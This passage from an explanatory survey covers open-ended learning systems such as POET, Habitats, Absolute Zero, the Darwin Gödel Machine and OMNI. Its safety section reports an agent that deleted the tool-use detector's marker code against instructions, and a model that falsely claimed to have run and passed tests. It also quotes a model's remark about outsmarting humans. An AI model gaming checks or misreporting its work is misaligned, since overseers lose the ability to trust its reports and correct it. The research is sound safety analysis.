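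A common score is *regret*, the difference between the best possible result on a level and the student's current result. Suppose solving a level earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. If the student succeeds in 95% of attempts at a solvable level, the regret is 0.05; at 30%, it is 0.7. An impossible level has a regret of 0, so a teacher that chooses high-regret levels avoids both impossible levels and those the student has already mastered.

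The best possible result is usually unknown, so programs have to estimate it. Dennis and colleagues use the score of their second agent. Another method uses the student's own best result so far. If the student has never solved a level, that best result is 0, so the estimated regret is 0 whether the level is solvable or impossible, even though the true regret of a solvable level is 1, the maximum.

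*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use such estimates. Prioritized Level Replay generates random levels and stores those with high regret for further practice. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored levels, such as moving an object, which is similar to how POET mutates its courses.

A teacher that chooses levels by regret may choose ones that are nearly identical, and some regret remains however long the student trains. Suppose a goal lies behind one of two identical doors. The best policy for that level goes straight to the correct door, but a student that can't see behind the doors has to guess. The teacher may keep choosing this level even though the student has nothing more to learn from it, much as a curious agent keeps watching a noisy television.

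Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also cite research showing that common estimates of regret follow the student's success rate more closely than they do true regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* instead favours levels the student sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. POET's range of 50 to 300 has a similar purpose.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates of regret miss challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. A single score for a large finished maze gives the teacher little information about which walls made it useful. Their program gives the teacher more frequent feedback. According to *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), it generates parts of a level while the student explores. Combined with a new estimate of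 regret, it consistently outperformed earlier methods, particularly in larger environments.

Better estimates of regret do not change the reward. Language models can now write whole environments as code, as in OMNI-EPIC, so a generator can produce a much wider range of environments than it could from a list of obstacles.

### Generating the task as well as the level

XLand, a 2021 project by DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, varied both the worlds and the tasks within them. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, it generated candidates and rejected those that failed hand-written rules. People therefore still decided what counted as a suitable exercise.

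Regret-based methods mostly generated levels for a single fixed task. ATLAS, a system by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, generates both levels and tasks. Its levels are grids of rooms containing balls, keys, squares and doors. Each task is a *reward machine*, a chart of stages and the events that move the agent between them. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the agent reaches the second stage when it faces a ball, and gets a reward of 1 when it then faces a red square.

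When tasks and levels were chosen separately at random, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, since a task might, for example, be to open a red door in a level with no doors. Agents trained on these random pairs learned almost nothing. When ATLAS stored pairs with high regret, nearly all of them were eventually solvable, and agents learned well. One version started with a single room, one object and a one-stage task, and reached comparable results through mutation alone.

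When the researchers limited tasks to objects present in the level in a further test, 83.4% of random pairs of tasks and levels were solvable, and selecting pairs at random worked as well as selecting them by regret. ATLAS's advantage therefore comes mainly from filtering out impossible pairs, which matters a great deal when there are many of them.

ATLAS generates a standard of success for each level, but it builds that standard from a vocabulary that people wrote. The vocabulary consists of events in which an agent faces, carries or puts down objects of given kinds and colours. ATLAS can combine these events into long instructions that nobody thought of, but it can't require an agent to finish quickly or leave the room tidy.

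Systems for language models divide the work similarly. In *GenEnv* (2025), one model writes tasks with target answers, and another tries to solve them. The solver earns a reward for matching the target answer, even if that answer is wrong. The task-writer earns one for keeping the solver's success rate near a chosen level. People choose that level and the rule for comparing answers.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes other systems in which a model sets and solves problems, but a fixed procedure, such as running the code, checks the answers. According to the survey, POET's reward also came from outside the system.

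### Evolving the reward in a fixed world

Habitats, a system from Google DeepMind (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), reverses POET's arrangement by keeping the environment fixed and evolving the rewards. A language model writes each reward as a short Python program. The system trains a policy on each new reward, then tests every policy on every reward in the population. A reward and its policy survive only if that policy scores higher than a random policy and no other policy does better on the same reward.

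Suppose one policy learned to run fast and another learned to take long strides. If the fast policy scores 6 on the reward for long strides and the long-stride policy scores 5, the program removes that reward and the long-stride policy. A second prompt then has the language model choose parents, based on the survivors and how much their policies differ, and describe new rewards in words. One description, for a simulated two-legged runner called Cheetah, was "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", and the resulting policy learned to run backwards.

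In a card game with no set task, the rewards progressed from ones for putting cards in ascending order to ones for patterns that combined spacing, prime numbers and divisibility. At one point, a policy trained on an arithmetic pattern did so well on other rewards that it displaced several specialists, but later generations restored the variety.

Bolouri and colleagues then tested whether the policies were useful for ten card tasks chosen before evolution began. A new agent learned to switch between 15 evolved policies. After 10,000 rounds of practice, it won about 62% of comparisons with agents that had trained from scratch for 20,000 rounds. Agents using policies from a version of Habitats without the planning prompt won about 53%. These round counts exclude the computation used to evolve the policies, which is worthwhile only if people reuse the policies for enough tasks. The results are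 encouraging, but with three evolutionary runs per method, the size of the benefit from planning remains uncertain.

Habitats goes further than POET or ATLAS in generating standards of success, since a reward can be any program that uses the available information about the environment. But a reward can survive without being worthwhile. For example, a reward for staying motionless could survive indefinitely if its policy stayed motionless more reliably than a random one and no other policy did better. Whether the population also contains gallops and card games depends largely on what the language model proposes. When the researchers changed only the model, from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon, the measured diversity in the card game more than doubled.

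People also chose the survival rule, the four environments and the information that a reward program could use. Bolouri and colleagues say these limits rule out any claim of unlimited open-ended evolution, and they suggest evolving rewards and environments together next.

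## The proposal for AI-generating algorithms

POET and Habitats each automate part of an agent's training and leave the rest to people. In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019), one of POET's designers, proposed automating nearly all of it. His *AI-generating algorithm* would start from a few simple ingredients and learn how to produce general AI, which he defines as AI roughly as smart as people or smarter.

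### Three things to learn instead of design

Clune thinks most researchers follow a "manual" path, in which they invent the components of intelligence one at a time and somebody will eventually have to combine them. He lists more than fifty candidate components, including attention, memory and planning. Fitting them together could take an effort like the Apollo programme, because a component that works well with some others may fail with the rest.

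Clune divides the work of an AI-generating algorithm into three "pillars": learning the architecture (how the parts of a neural network connect), learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training environments, along with the rewards that define success in them.

Learning a learning algorithm takes two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns a new task, and in the outer loop, a program adjusts the agent to learn the next task faster. The can-collecting robot might practise in hundreds of offices, each with the charger in a different place. The outer loop would reward it for quickly finding and remembering the charger in an unfamiliar office, so memorising any one office wouldn't help. But researchers still have to supply the offices, so Clune adds the third pillar, which he considers the hardest and the least studied.

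Clune argues mainly from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program whole systems by hand. Later they wrote only the features by hand, such as detectors for edges and textures, and an algorithm learned how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to learn the features too, and the learned systems performed better. By 2019, programs that search for network architectures had also beaten human designs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in the rest of machine learning.

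This history supports the first two pillars better than the third. As in Sutton's examples, people had already specified the problem, in this case naming the objects in pictures. For the third pillar, Clune relies more on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without a teacher, and he admits that this took an enormous amount of computation.

### With and without a target

In what Clune calls the *target-task approach*, a program generates environments that prepare an agent for a task people have chosen. His group tried this with handwritten digits. One network generated training images for a second, whose score on real digits guided changes to the first. The generated images looked nothing like digits, yet the second network learned from them four times as fast as from real digits.

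Clune doubts that this approach could produce general intelligence. People would first have to define intelligence and measure it. Even a good test would be useless at the start, which he illustrates with Stanley and Lehman's example of giving IQ tests to bacteria and trying to breed from the best scorers. Later, the test could mislead the search, as closeness to the goal did in the maze. He adds that rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year wouldn't have led to the microwave oven, because the technology came from radar research.

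His alternative is an algorithm that keeps generating new environments and agents that can cope with them. He expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of these environments. People would not have to define general intelligence or write a score for it, because "we will know it when we see it", but they would still have to judge whether it had emerged.

The microwave oven is a good example of an unplanned invention, but Clune chose it because it succeeded. It doesn't show how many undirected searches found nothing useful, which matters to anyone paying for the computation.

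### An encoding for any environment

POET's encoding can express only obstacle courses, and Clune wants one that can express every possible learning environment. He calls such an encoding *Darwin Complete*, by analogy with *Turing complete*, the term for a system that can in principle carry out any computation. Recurrent neural networks, which have a memory because they feed their activity back into themselves, are Turing complete, so such a network could in principle generate anything from labelled images to a virtual world with sound and touch.

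An encoding this unrestricted is hard to search. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images, and nearly all of them look like static. Clune acknowledges that the search may be intractable and suggests requiring every environment to obey a simulation of real physics. Designers would then be constraining the environments again, though in much more general terms than POET's stumps and gaps.

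### What makes an environment worth generating?

With a free encoding, nearly everything depends on what the generator is rewarded for, and Clune says he doesn't know what that should be. He tentatively suggests two criteria. The first is transfer: agents trained in earlier environments should learn the new one faster than agents starting from scratch. The second is learning progress, which rules out environments that are too easy or too hard.

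Suppose robots with experience of other offices learn to find the charger in a new office in 300 attempts, while untrained robots need 1,000. The new office meets the criteria for both learning progress and transfer. If its doors opened according to an arbitrary code, both groups might need 1,000 attempts. The office would then fail on transfer, because the experienced robots would still be learning but nothing they already knew would help. It would fail on learning progress if the experienced robots found the charger immediately.

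Environments that nobody wants could also pass tests of learning progress and transfer. For example, an agent could make steady progress at memorising telephone directories, and it would also show transfer if earlier directories had taught it a general technique for memorising.

Clune raises this problem himself, asking how to keep the generator's output relevant to us and our universe. He suggests, among other things, giving the generator internet access so that it can build tasks from real images, videos and textbook problems. This human data would make the tasks relevant to us, which the two criteria do not require. He also thinks a truly general but alien intelligence could learn to communicate with us and would be fascinating in its own right.

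He conceded that people would choose some building blocks in his approach too, which might include the kinds of artificial neuron, the use of populations, and the rule that moves agents between environments. He bet that this list would be shorter than the one for the manual approach. He thought his path was more likely to reach general AI first, but he was very unsure, partly because the necessary computing power didn't yet exist.

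### A model that sets its own problems

Later systems have automated parts of the plan, usually starting from language models that had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model write coding problems and solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The researchers defined three types of task:

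- Deduction: the model sees the program and the 3, and has to predict the 7.
- Abduction: it sees the program and the 7, and has to find an input that produces 7.
- Induction: it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

To write a deduction or abduction problem, the model looks at some of its earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different. A *code executor* then runs the new problem's program in Python. The system rejects the program if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a package on a list of risky ones, or gives different outputs on two runs. The model attempts the remaining problems, and the executor checks its answers. Training then improves the model at both proposing and solving problems.

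The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise r = 1 − s

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem. A problem that it solves twice earns the proposer 0.75, and one that it solves six times earns 0.25. A problem with no successes earns nothing, so very hard problems are risky for the proposer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, all eight will fail about two-thirds of the time, and the proposer's expected reward is 0.29. With a 25% chance, the expected reward is 0.65, which is close to the maximum.

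Zhao and colleagues intend this reward to capture how much the solver would improve by practising a problem, but the formula measures only how often the solver succeeds now. Suppose a program puts a number through a long scrambling calculation and returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. The system wouldn't reject this program, because it always returns the same output for the same input. A solver that can't follow the calculation still guesses right a quarter of the time, so the proposer could keep getting nearly the maximum reward for problems that teach nothing. Similarly, a curious agent can keep getting rewarded for watching a noisy television that it can't learn from.

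The method worked well with a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised for coding. Although the model practised only on code, its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, and its coding average rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Overall it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. The method did less well with Llama 3.1, a weaker starting model, which gained 3.2 points from setting its own problems and 4.5 from a method that used human-selected ones.

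The "zero" in the title applies only to this last stage of training. The model couldn't have written a working program at the start without what it had already learned from human text and code.

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed, using the general version of Qwen2.5:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8% |
| Proposer follows instructions but gets no training | 45.4% |
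| Proposer doesn't see earlier problems | 43.8% |
| No induction tasks | 43.8% |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3% |

Training the proposer, the part closest to Clune's third pillar, made the least difference. The range of task types, which people had chosen, mattered more. The comparison covers only one model, so the ranking could change with another.

In this system, Python provides the environment for the problems and checks every answer. The model can therefore set itself an endless supply of puzzles about programs, but it cannot set problems that Python is unable to check, such as whether an apology is sincere. *SPADE* (2026) goes further by generating whole executable environments, using a hint-based estimate of regret to target the limit of the agent's ability.

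### An agent that rewrites its own code

Absolute Zero changes a language model's weights and leaves the surrounding software alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the weights fixed, and a coding agent rewrites the software around them, including its tools and the way it works through a task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name from a theoretical design by Schmidhuber, in which a program changes itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues use tests instead:

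1. The archive starts with one agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive.
3. A separate language model reads a record of the parent's failures and suggests one general improvement.
4. The parent makes that improvement in its own code, which creates a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

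The rule for joining the archive is a minimal criterion, but scores still affect who reproduces. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, although it counts offspring and doesn't compare what agents do.

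They tested the system on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The table shows the best agent's score on a subset of each benchmark after the system had generated 80 agents.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
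| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive was clearly important, because the system barely improved when it built only on the latest agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a stricter rule for keeping agents might have discarded them. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents also make better changes, accounts for a smaller part of the gain, since the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench when the starting agent made every change.

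The changes were sensible engineering, such as adding tools to view and replace part of a file instead of the whole, and trying a task several times and having a language model choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the improved software also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models, but their Polyglot results offer little support for this. Software evolved on that benchmark with one model raised the scores of two others by only about one percentage point each.

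People wrote the benchmarks' problems, removed unsolvable ones from SWE-bench, and wrote the tests that decide whether an agent has solved a problem. A change that makes an agent's code easier for users to understand, but does not help the agent pass more tests, therefore gives it no advantage. Zhang and colleagues also kept the language models fixed, along with the rules for the archive and for choosing parents. They suggest evolving the tasks alongside the agents, so that improvement no longer depends on a single objective.

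### Successors

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a possible parent by the combined success rate of the agent and its descendants. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Suppose one agent passes 5 of 10 tests and its two children pass 2 of 10 each, for a combined rate of 9 out of 30, or 30%. Another agent passes only 3 of 10, but its two children pass 6 of 10 each, for a combined rate of 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second agent as a parent despite its lower individual score.

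The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at changing itself. This is reasonable for coding, but an agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't necessarily become better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combined the part that performs the task and the part that modifies the agent into one program that can edit both parts. The system improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, and it added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance to its own code.

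The part that makes changes then helped produce agents that grade mathematics solutions, a task it hadn't been used for before. People still set the benchmarks, the evaluation method, the language models and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The paper states that its results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

Iacob and colleagues let the evaluator change too. Their search runs in stages, and within each stage one AI reviewer grades all the agents' work. Meanwhile, new reviewers compete to match human judgements or test results that the researchers have set aside. If one beats the current reviewer, it takes over for the next stage, and the program deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer.

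On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, their agent combined this changing reviewer with the benchmark's own tests. It passed 82.1% of new tasks using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. An agent found by a search with fixed evaluation passed 75.0%, and the same model in standard software passed 68.8%.

The method can also be applied to writing scientific papers, where no test can determine whether a paper is good. Reviewers had to match real decisions to accept or reject papers, and the acceptance rate for the system's own papers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. AI judges decided whether to accept the system's papers, so the increase is better evidence that the system learned to satisfy AI reviewers than to do good science.

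The researchers also found that some AI reviewers were too lenient towards AI-written papers, so they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting such papers when an earlier reviewer had accepted them. The evaluator can now change from one stage to the next, but only within limits set by human decisions. Human judgement therefore now enters through the data instead of the score.

### Less specification, less control

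Clune considers his approach more dangerous than the manual one. People who build an AI piece by piece have some control over what each piece does and some understanding of why it works. An AI-generating algorithm would leave more to the process, which may favour traits that nobody wants. If agents survive by ruthless competition, for instance, the successful ones may be violent or deceptive. Clune also thinks that general AI could appear suddenly if someone happened to combine the right ingredients with enough computing power. He asks whether, if virtual agents can suffer, it would be ethical to let them do so because it helps to produce AI.

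Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can predictably control the creativity of open-ended systems. People want open-ended search because it finds things they didn't foresee, and some of those things may be harmful. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that a constraint may work early on and fail later. For example, a rule that stops robots from opening a door may be enough until they learn to ask people to open it. The paper also points out that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on human values, has usually assumed that a system pursues an objective people wrote. In an open-ended system, values can emerge and change without anyone stating them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related worry that open-ended improvement may degenerate unless people can control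 it.

In Absolute Zero, the Llama model wrote while working on a problem that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The model was rewarded for correct answers, suitable difficulty and proper formatting, so nothing in its rewards discouraged such a passage. The passage doesn't show that the model had this aim, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model that sets its own problems still needs oversight.

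One reply to the safety argument is that a written objective doesn't guarantee control either. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from pretending to use tools. The underlying language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had passed, when it had run none. The researchers' software added markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text revealed a pretence. One agent removed the code that added the markers, against its instructions. The pretending continued, but the agent got a perfect score of 2 because the detector could no longer find it.

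This is good evidence that agents can exploit a badly written objective, but not that a system without an objective would be safer. The researchers could recognise the cheating because they had stated what they wanted. In a fully open-ended system, they would have no stated goal to compare the result with.

The same experiment also supports the more hopeful view that people can direct self-improvement towards safety. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing false reports of tool use from its output. But people had to specify this goal too, so the gain in safety came from making the search less open-ended.

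Zhang and colleagues also ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and found no malicious behaviour. They suggest giving future systems a part that the agent can't modify and that can halt the rest. Measures like these limit the damage an agent can do while people study it, but they don't determine what it values.

Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should pursue open-endedness and safety together. They want to guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that people can understand and benefit from. They expect open-ended discovery to help people manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies have developed new norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. Their requirement that people can learn from what a system produces would rule out some inscrutable results. But people can learn from a clear recipe for a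 poison, so someone would still have to judge which discoveries are beneficial.

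## OMNI, which asks a language model what is interesting

Most of the tasks an agent can learn are trivial variations on ones it already knows, and a reward for learning progress doesn't rule them out. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has learned to set a table and could spend years learning to set it again with the silverware in slightly different positions. The paper argues that agents also need a way to tell which learnable tasks are interesting, and it uses a language model to judge this.

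The team included Lehman, Stanley and Clune, who had worked on novelty search and POET. They argue that formulas for novelty or interest keep failing once an algorithm optimises them. The algorithm may, for instance, produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. People can recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and they often write about what interests or bores them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a language model trained on that writing has learned what people find interesting. They call a model used to judge what is interesting a *model of interestingness*.

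### How OMNI picks a task

In its basic form, OMNI starts from a fixed list of tasks and regularly updates how often the agent practises each one:

1. The program tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rates for what random actions would achieve.
2. It compares a recent average of each success rate with a slower-moving one. The gap is the learning progress. A fall counts as much as a rise, so the agent also practises skills it is forgetting.
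3. It takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
4. It tells the language model that the agent can do the tasks labelled interesting so far, and the model marks which of the remaining tasks are boring. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until every task has a label.
5. It turns learning progress into a weight for each task and multiplies the weights of boring tasks by 0.001. The agent then practises tasks in proportion to their weights.

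Step 2 also gives more weight to changes at low success rates, because early successes are rare and easy to miss. A rise from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 80% to 90%.

Suppose an agent is improving equally fast at ten tasks. Nine are to collect different numbers of pieces of wood, from 2 to 10, and the tenth is to build a table. If tasks were chosen by learning progress alone, the agent would spend a tenth of its practice on the table. If the language model marks the nine wood tasks as boring, the agent spends more than 99% of its practice on the table.

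### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. In a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies, they chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that always counted as failures. BabyAI, a grid of rooms with coloured objects, had 1,364 tasks, such as going to an object and then opening a door. The third was a realistic kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where the language model GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote the conditions for checking them.

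The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20%, or 60% in the kitchen environment.

| World | Tasks chosen uniformly | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks and repeats | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

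In Crafter, OMNI's agents even learned more of the repetitive tasks, although they rarely practised them, probably because an agent that is good at finding wood can easily find more.

The Crafter result is weaker evidence of the language model's own sense of what is interesting than it seems. In Crafter, the researchers gave GPT-3 three worked examples. In one, the agent can already collect wood, and the answers label collecting two or three pieces as boring and the other kinds of task as interesting. The researchers had used the same rule to create the boring tasks. OMNI did about as well as an "oracle" that used the researchers' own labels, which shows that GPT-3 could apply their distinction. The BabyAI instructions also included worked examples, in which new combinations of familiar actions were labelled boring.

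The kitchen instructions had no examples, but the comparison there was uneven. The other two methods drew random sequences of up to ten conditions, most of them too hard, while GPT-4 was told to suggest tasks that suited the agent's abilities. OMNI's lead may therefore come more from easier tasks than from more interesting ones.

Another Crafter experiment added synonyms for existing tasks, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 marked these as boring, which would make sense for a learner who understood English, but the agent didn't and had to learn each wording separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks, only slightly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone, while the oracle learned 389. After the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent didn't understand synonyms, OMNI learned 393.

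### Writing the worlds in code

OMNI's agents still practised in worlds that people had built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds as well:

1. The program picks a task at random from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks that earlier robots failed.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
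3. A language model writes the task as Python code for a physics simulator. The code includes the objects, the reward, the rule for ending an attempt and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times.
4. A language model compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive, and the program discards it if the verdict is that it isn't interesting.
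5. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier one.
6. If the robot passes the success test, the task joins the archive as solved. If not, the language model revises the task, and after a set number of attempts the program stores it as a failure.

The robot trains on the reward, and a separate test determines whether it has succeeded. For the task "run forward", the reward might be higher for speed and regular leg movement, while the test only measures how far the robot got. The robot has less opportunity to game the test because it never trains on it.

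In one run, robots solved 16 tasks and failed six, and the interest check rejected one. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The team also did a longer run of 200 iterations without training robots, assuming that every task was solvable. This run began with three tasks that had no moving objects and went on to produce buttons, levers, moving platforms and balls to kick at moving targets.

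The generated success tests were only moderately reliable. In a study with 50 people, human judgments matched the test results 72.7% of the time. A language model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in the test, and the archive then records a skill that the robot doesn't have.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no archive and one in which the language model was never asked for interesting tasks. The full system produced a wider spread of tasks, as measured by embeddings. It also scored higher on an extended version of Enhanced POET's count of environments created and solved, which included only tasks that a language model judged interesting. The higher score is weak evidence for the interest check, because a system that uses a language model to generate interesting tasks should score well when a language model also judges which tasks are interesting.

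OMNI-EPIC's environment encoding is much freer than POET's, but the simulator still limits it. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no matches for the environments OMNI-EPIC generated, but they couldn't rule out that it was reproducing them from its training data.

### Generated worlds with a fixed target

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a later paper that shares two authors with OMNI-EPIC, also uses code generated by a language model, but for a task that the designer specifies. The model writes practice levels to help an agent get better at Craftax, a game of crafting, exploration and combat. The program builds on levels that the agent solves at least half the time, favouring those with high values of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A level solved half the time scores 0.25, so it is favoured over one solved 90% of the time, which scores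 0.09.

The agents scored 48.6 on average in the game, 17% higher than the best alternative's 41.6. They defeated the gnome warrior, a late-game enemy, in 15% of attempts, while agents trained by the other methods never did.

When the researchers withheld the earlier level and all information about the agent's performance, the score fell to 41.1, so the generated levels no longer helped. In this game, a language model's general sense of what makes good practice was useless without feedback from the learner. The researchers still don't know how to reliably tell useful stepping stones from distractions, but having a target game lets them find out afterwards.

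Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, instead try to define interestingness without relying on human taste. They consider something interesting if studying it is likely to help the agent compress its experience, that is, describe it more briefly. Memorising a telephone directory would score badly, because the stored numbers take up about as much space as the directory. But an elaborate pattern in an invented code could score well even if nobody had a use for it.

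### From the task list to the training data

OMNI removes some human work, because a language model can assess any task that somebody can describe. The human judgement behind that assessment now comes from the training data. It is harder to inspect there than in a task list, where anyone can read the items and object to one, because nobody can identify the sentences that led GPT-3 to label a task boring.

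People also wrote the instructions and starting tasks, picked the simulator, and corrected GPT-3's errors about synonyms. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and suggest correcting it with regular human feedback.

A language model's judgements of what is interesting come from human text, so they may be less reliable for ideas that text doesn't anticipate. Text written before 1945, for example, would have given a model little reason to connect radar with cooking, the link that led to the microwave oven. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a model could make good judgements beyond its training data if it is given a growing archive of discoveries, but they haven't tested this.

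It is easier to test whether language models have absorbed human notions of interest. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some university mathematics to rate how interesting competition problems were from 0 to 100, and compared their ratings with those of 12 language models. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Between two halves of the human group it was 0.72, so the best models matched the average human ratings about as well as people did. However, the study used only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", is easy to recognise as dull.

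The models matched the variety of human opinion less well. One model's ratings of a problem would have to move by 12 to 22 points on average to match the spread of human ratings, compared with 9.5 points for one half of the human group to match the other. Newer models weren't better at this, and GPT-5 was among the worst. The reasoning models' ratings of how interesting a problem was also rose almost exactly in line with their ratings of its difficulty, while the two were much less closely related in people's ratings. A system with a single model as judge could therefore discard tasks that a sizeable minority of people would enjoy.

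People found many of the problems written by language models interesting, but the best model's ratings had a squared correlation of only 0.11 with theirs. This is the most worrying result for OMNI-EPIC, in which language models judge tasks that language models wrote. Competition problems aren't robot tasks, and this part of the study was small, but good agreement on human-written material clearly doesn't guarantee good agreement on model-written material.

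### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Survey ratings may differ from what people choose in their work. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used choices that mathematicians had already made in Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. Mathlib contains about 237,000 theorems written by hand, and its contributors single some out by marking them as main results in a file's documentation (3,205 theorems), linking to them from curated lists such as "100 theorems", or referring to them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

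Gangloff measured features of each theorem that are available as soon as it has a proof. These include the length of the statement, the proof's length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the range of subfields it draws on. A statistical model learned from some of the files how much weight to give each feature, then ranked the theorems in the others. For comparison, a language model saw each statement with the theorem's name hidden and rated from 0 to 9 how significant working mathematicians would consider it.

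The study scores each ranking by *AUROC*, the probability that a theorem chosen by mathematicians ranks above one they didn't choose. Suppose two chosen theorems score 9 and 5, and three others score 7, 4 and 2. The chosen theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average. Gangloff compared theorems only within the same subfield, so a ranking couldn't score well just by favouring algebra.

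| Basis of the ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All measurable features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge had no training on these selections, so its scores support the claim that language models have absorbed a good deal of human taste. A few measurable features did slightly better, but they included the proof, which the judge had not been given. When given the proof, the judge matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists. The features also depend on human input, because their weights came from thousands of human choices.

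Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on curated lists to knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and treat as landmarks. The lead doesn't seem to come from simple recall of famous statements, because it was just as large on an undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of landmarks. In a test of picking the results that authors had put in their introductions, the judge also did slightly better on research papers posted after its release than on older ones. Both judges in the study were 2024 models, so current ones may do better.

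For research papers, where most of a proof's structure is implicit, features of the statement reached only 0.529, while the judge reached 0.669. Robot tasks have even less formal structure to measure, so a language model may be the only practical judge.

### Shared taste and its limits

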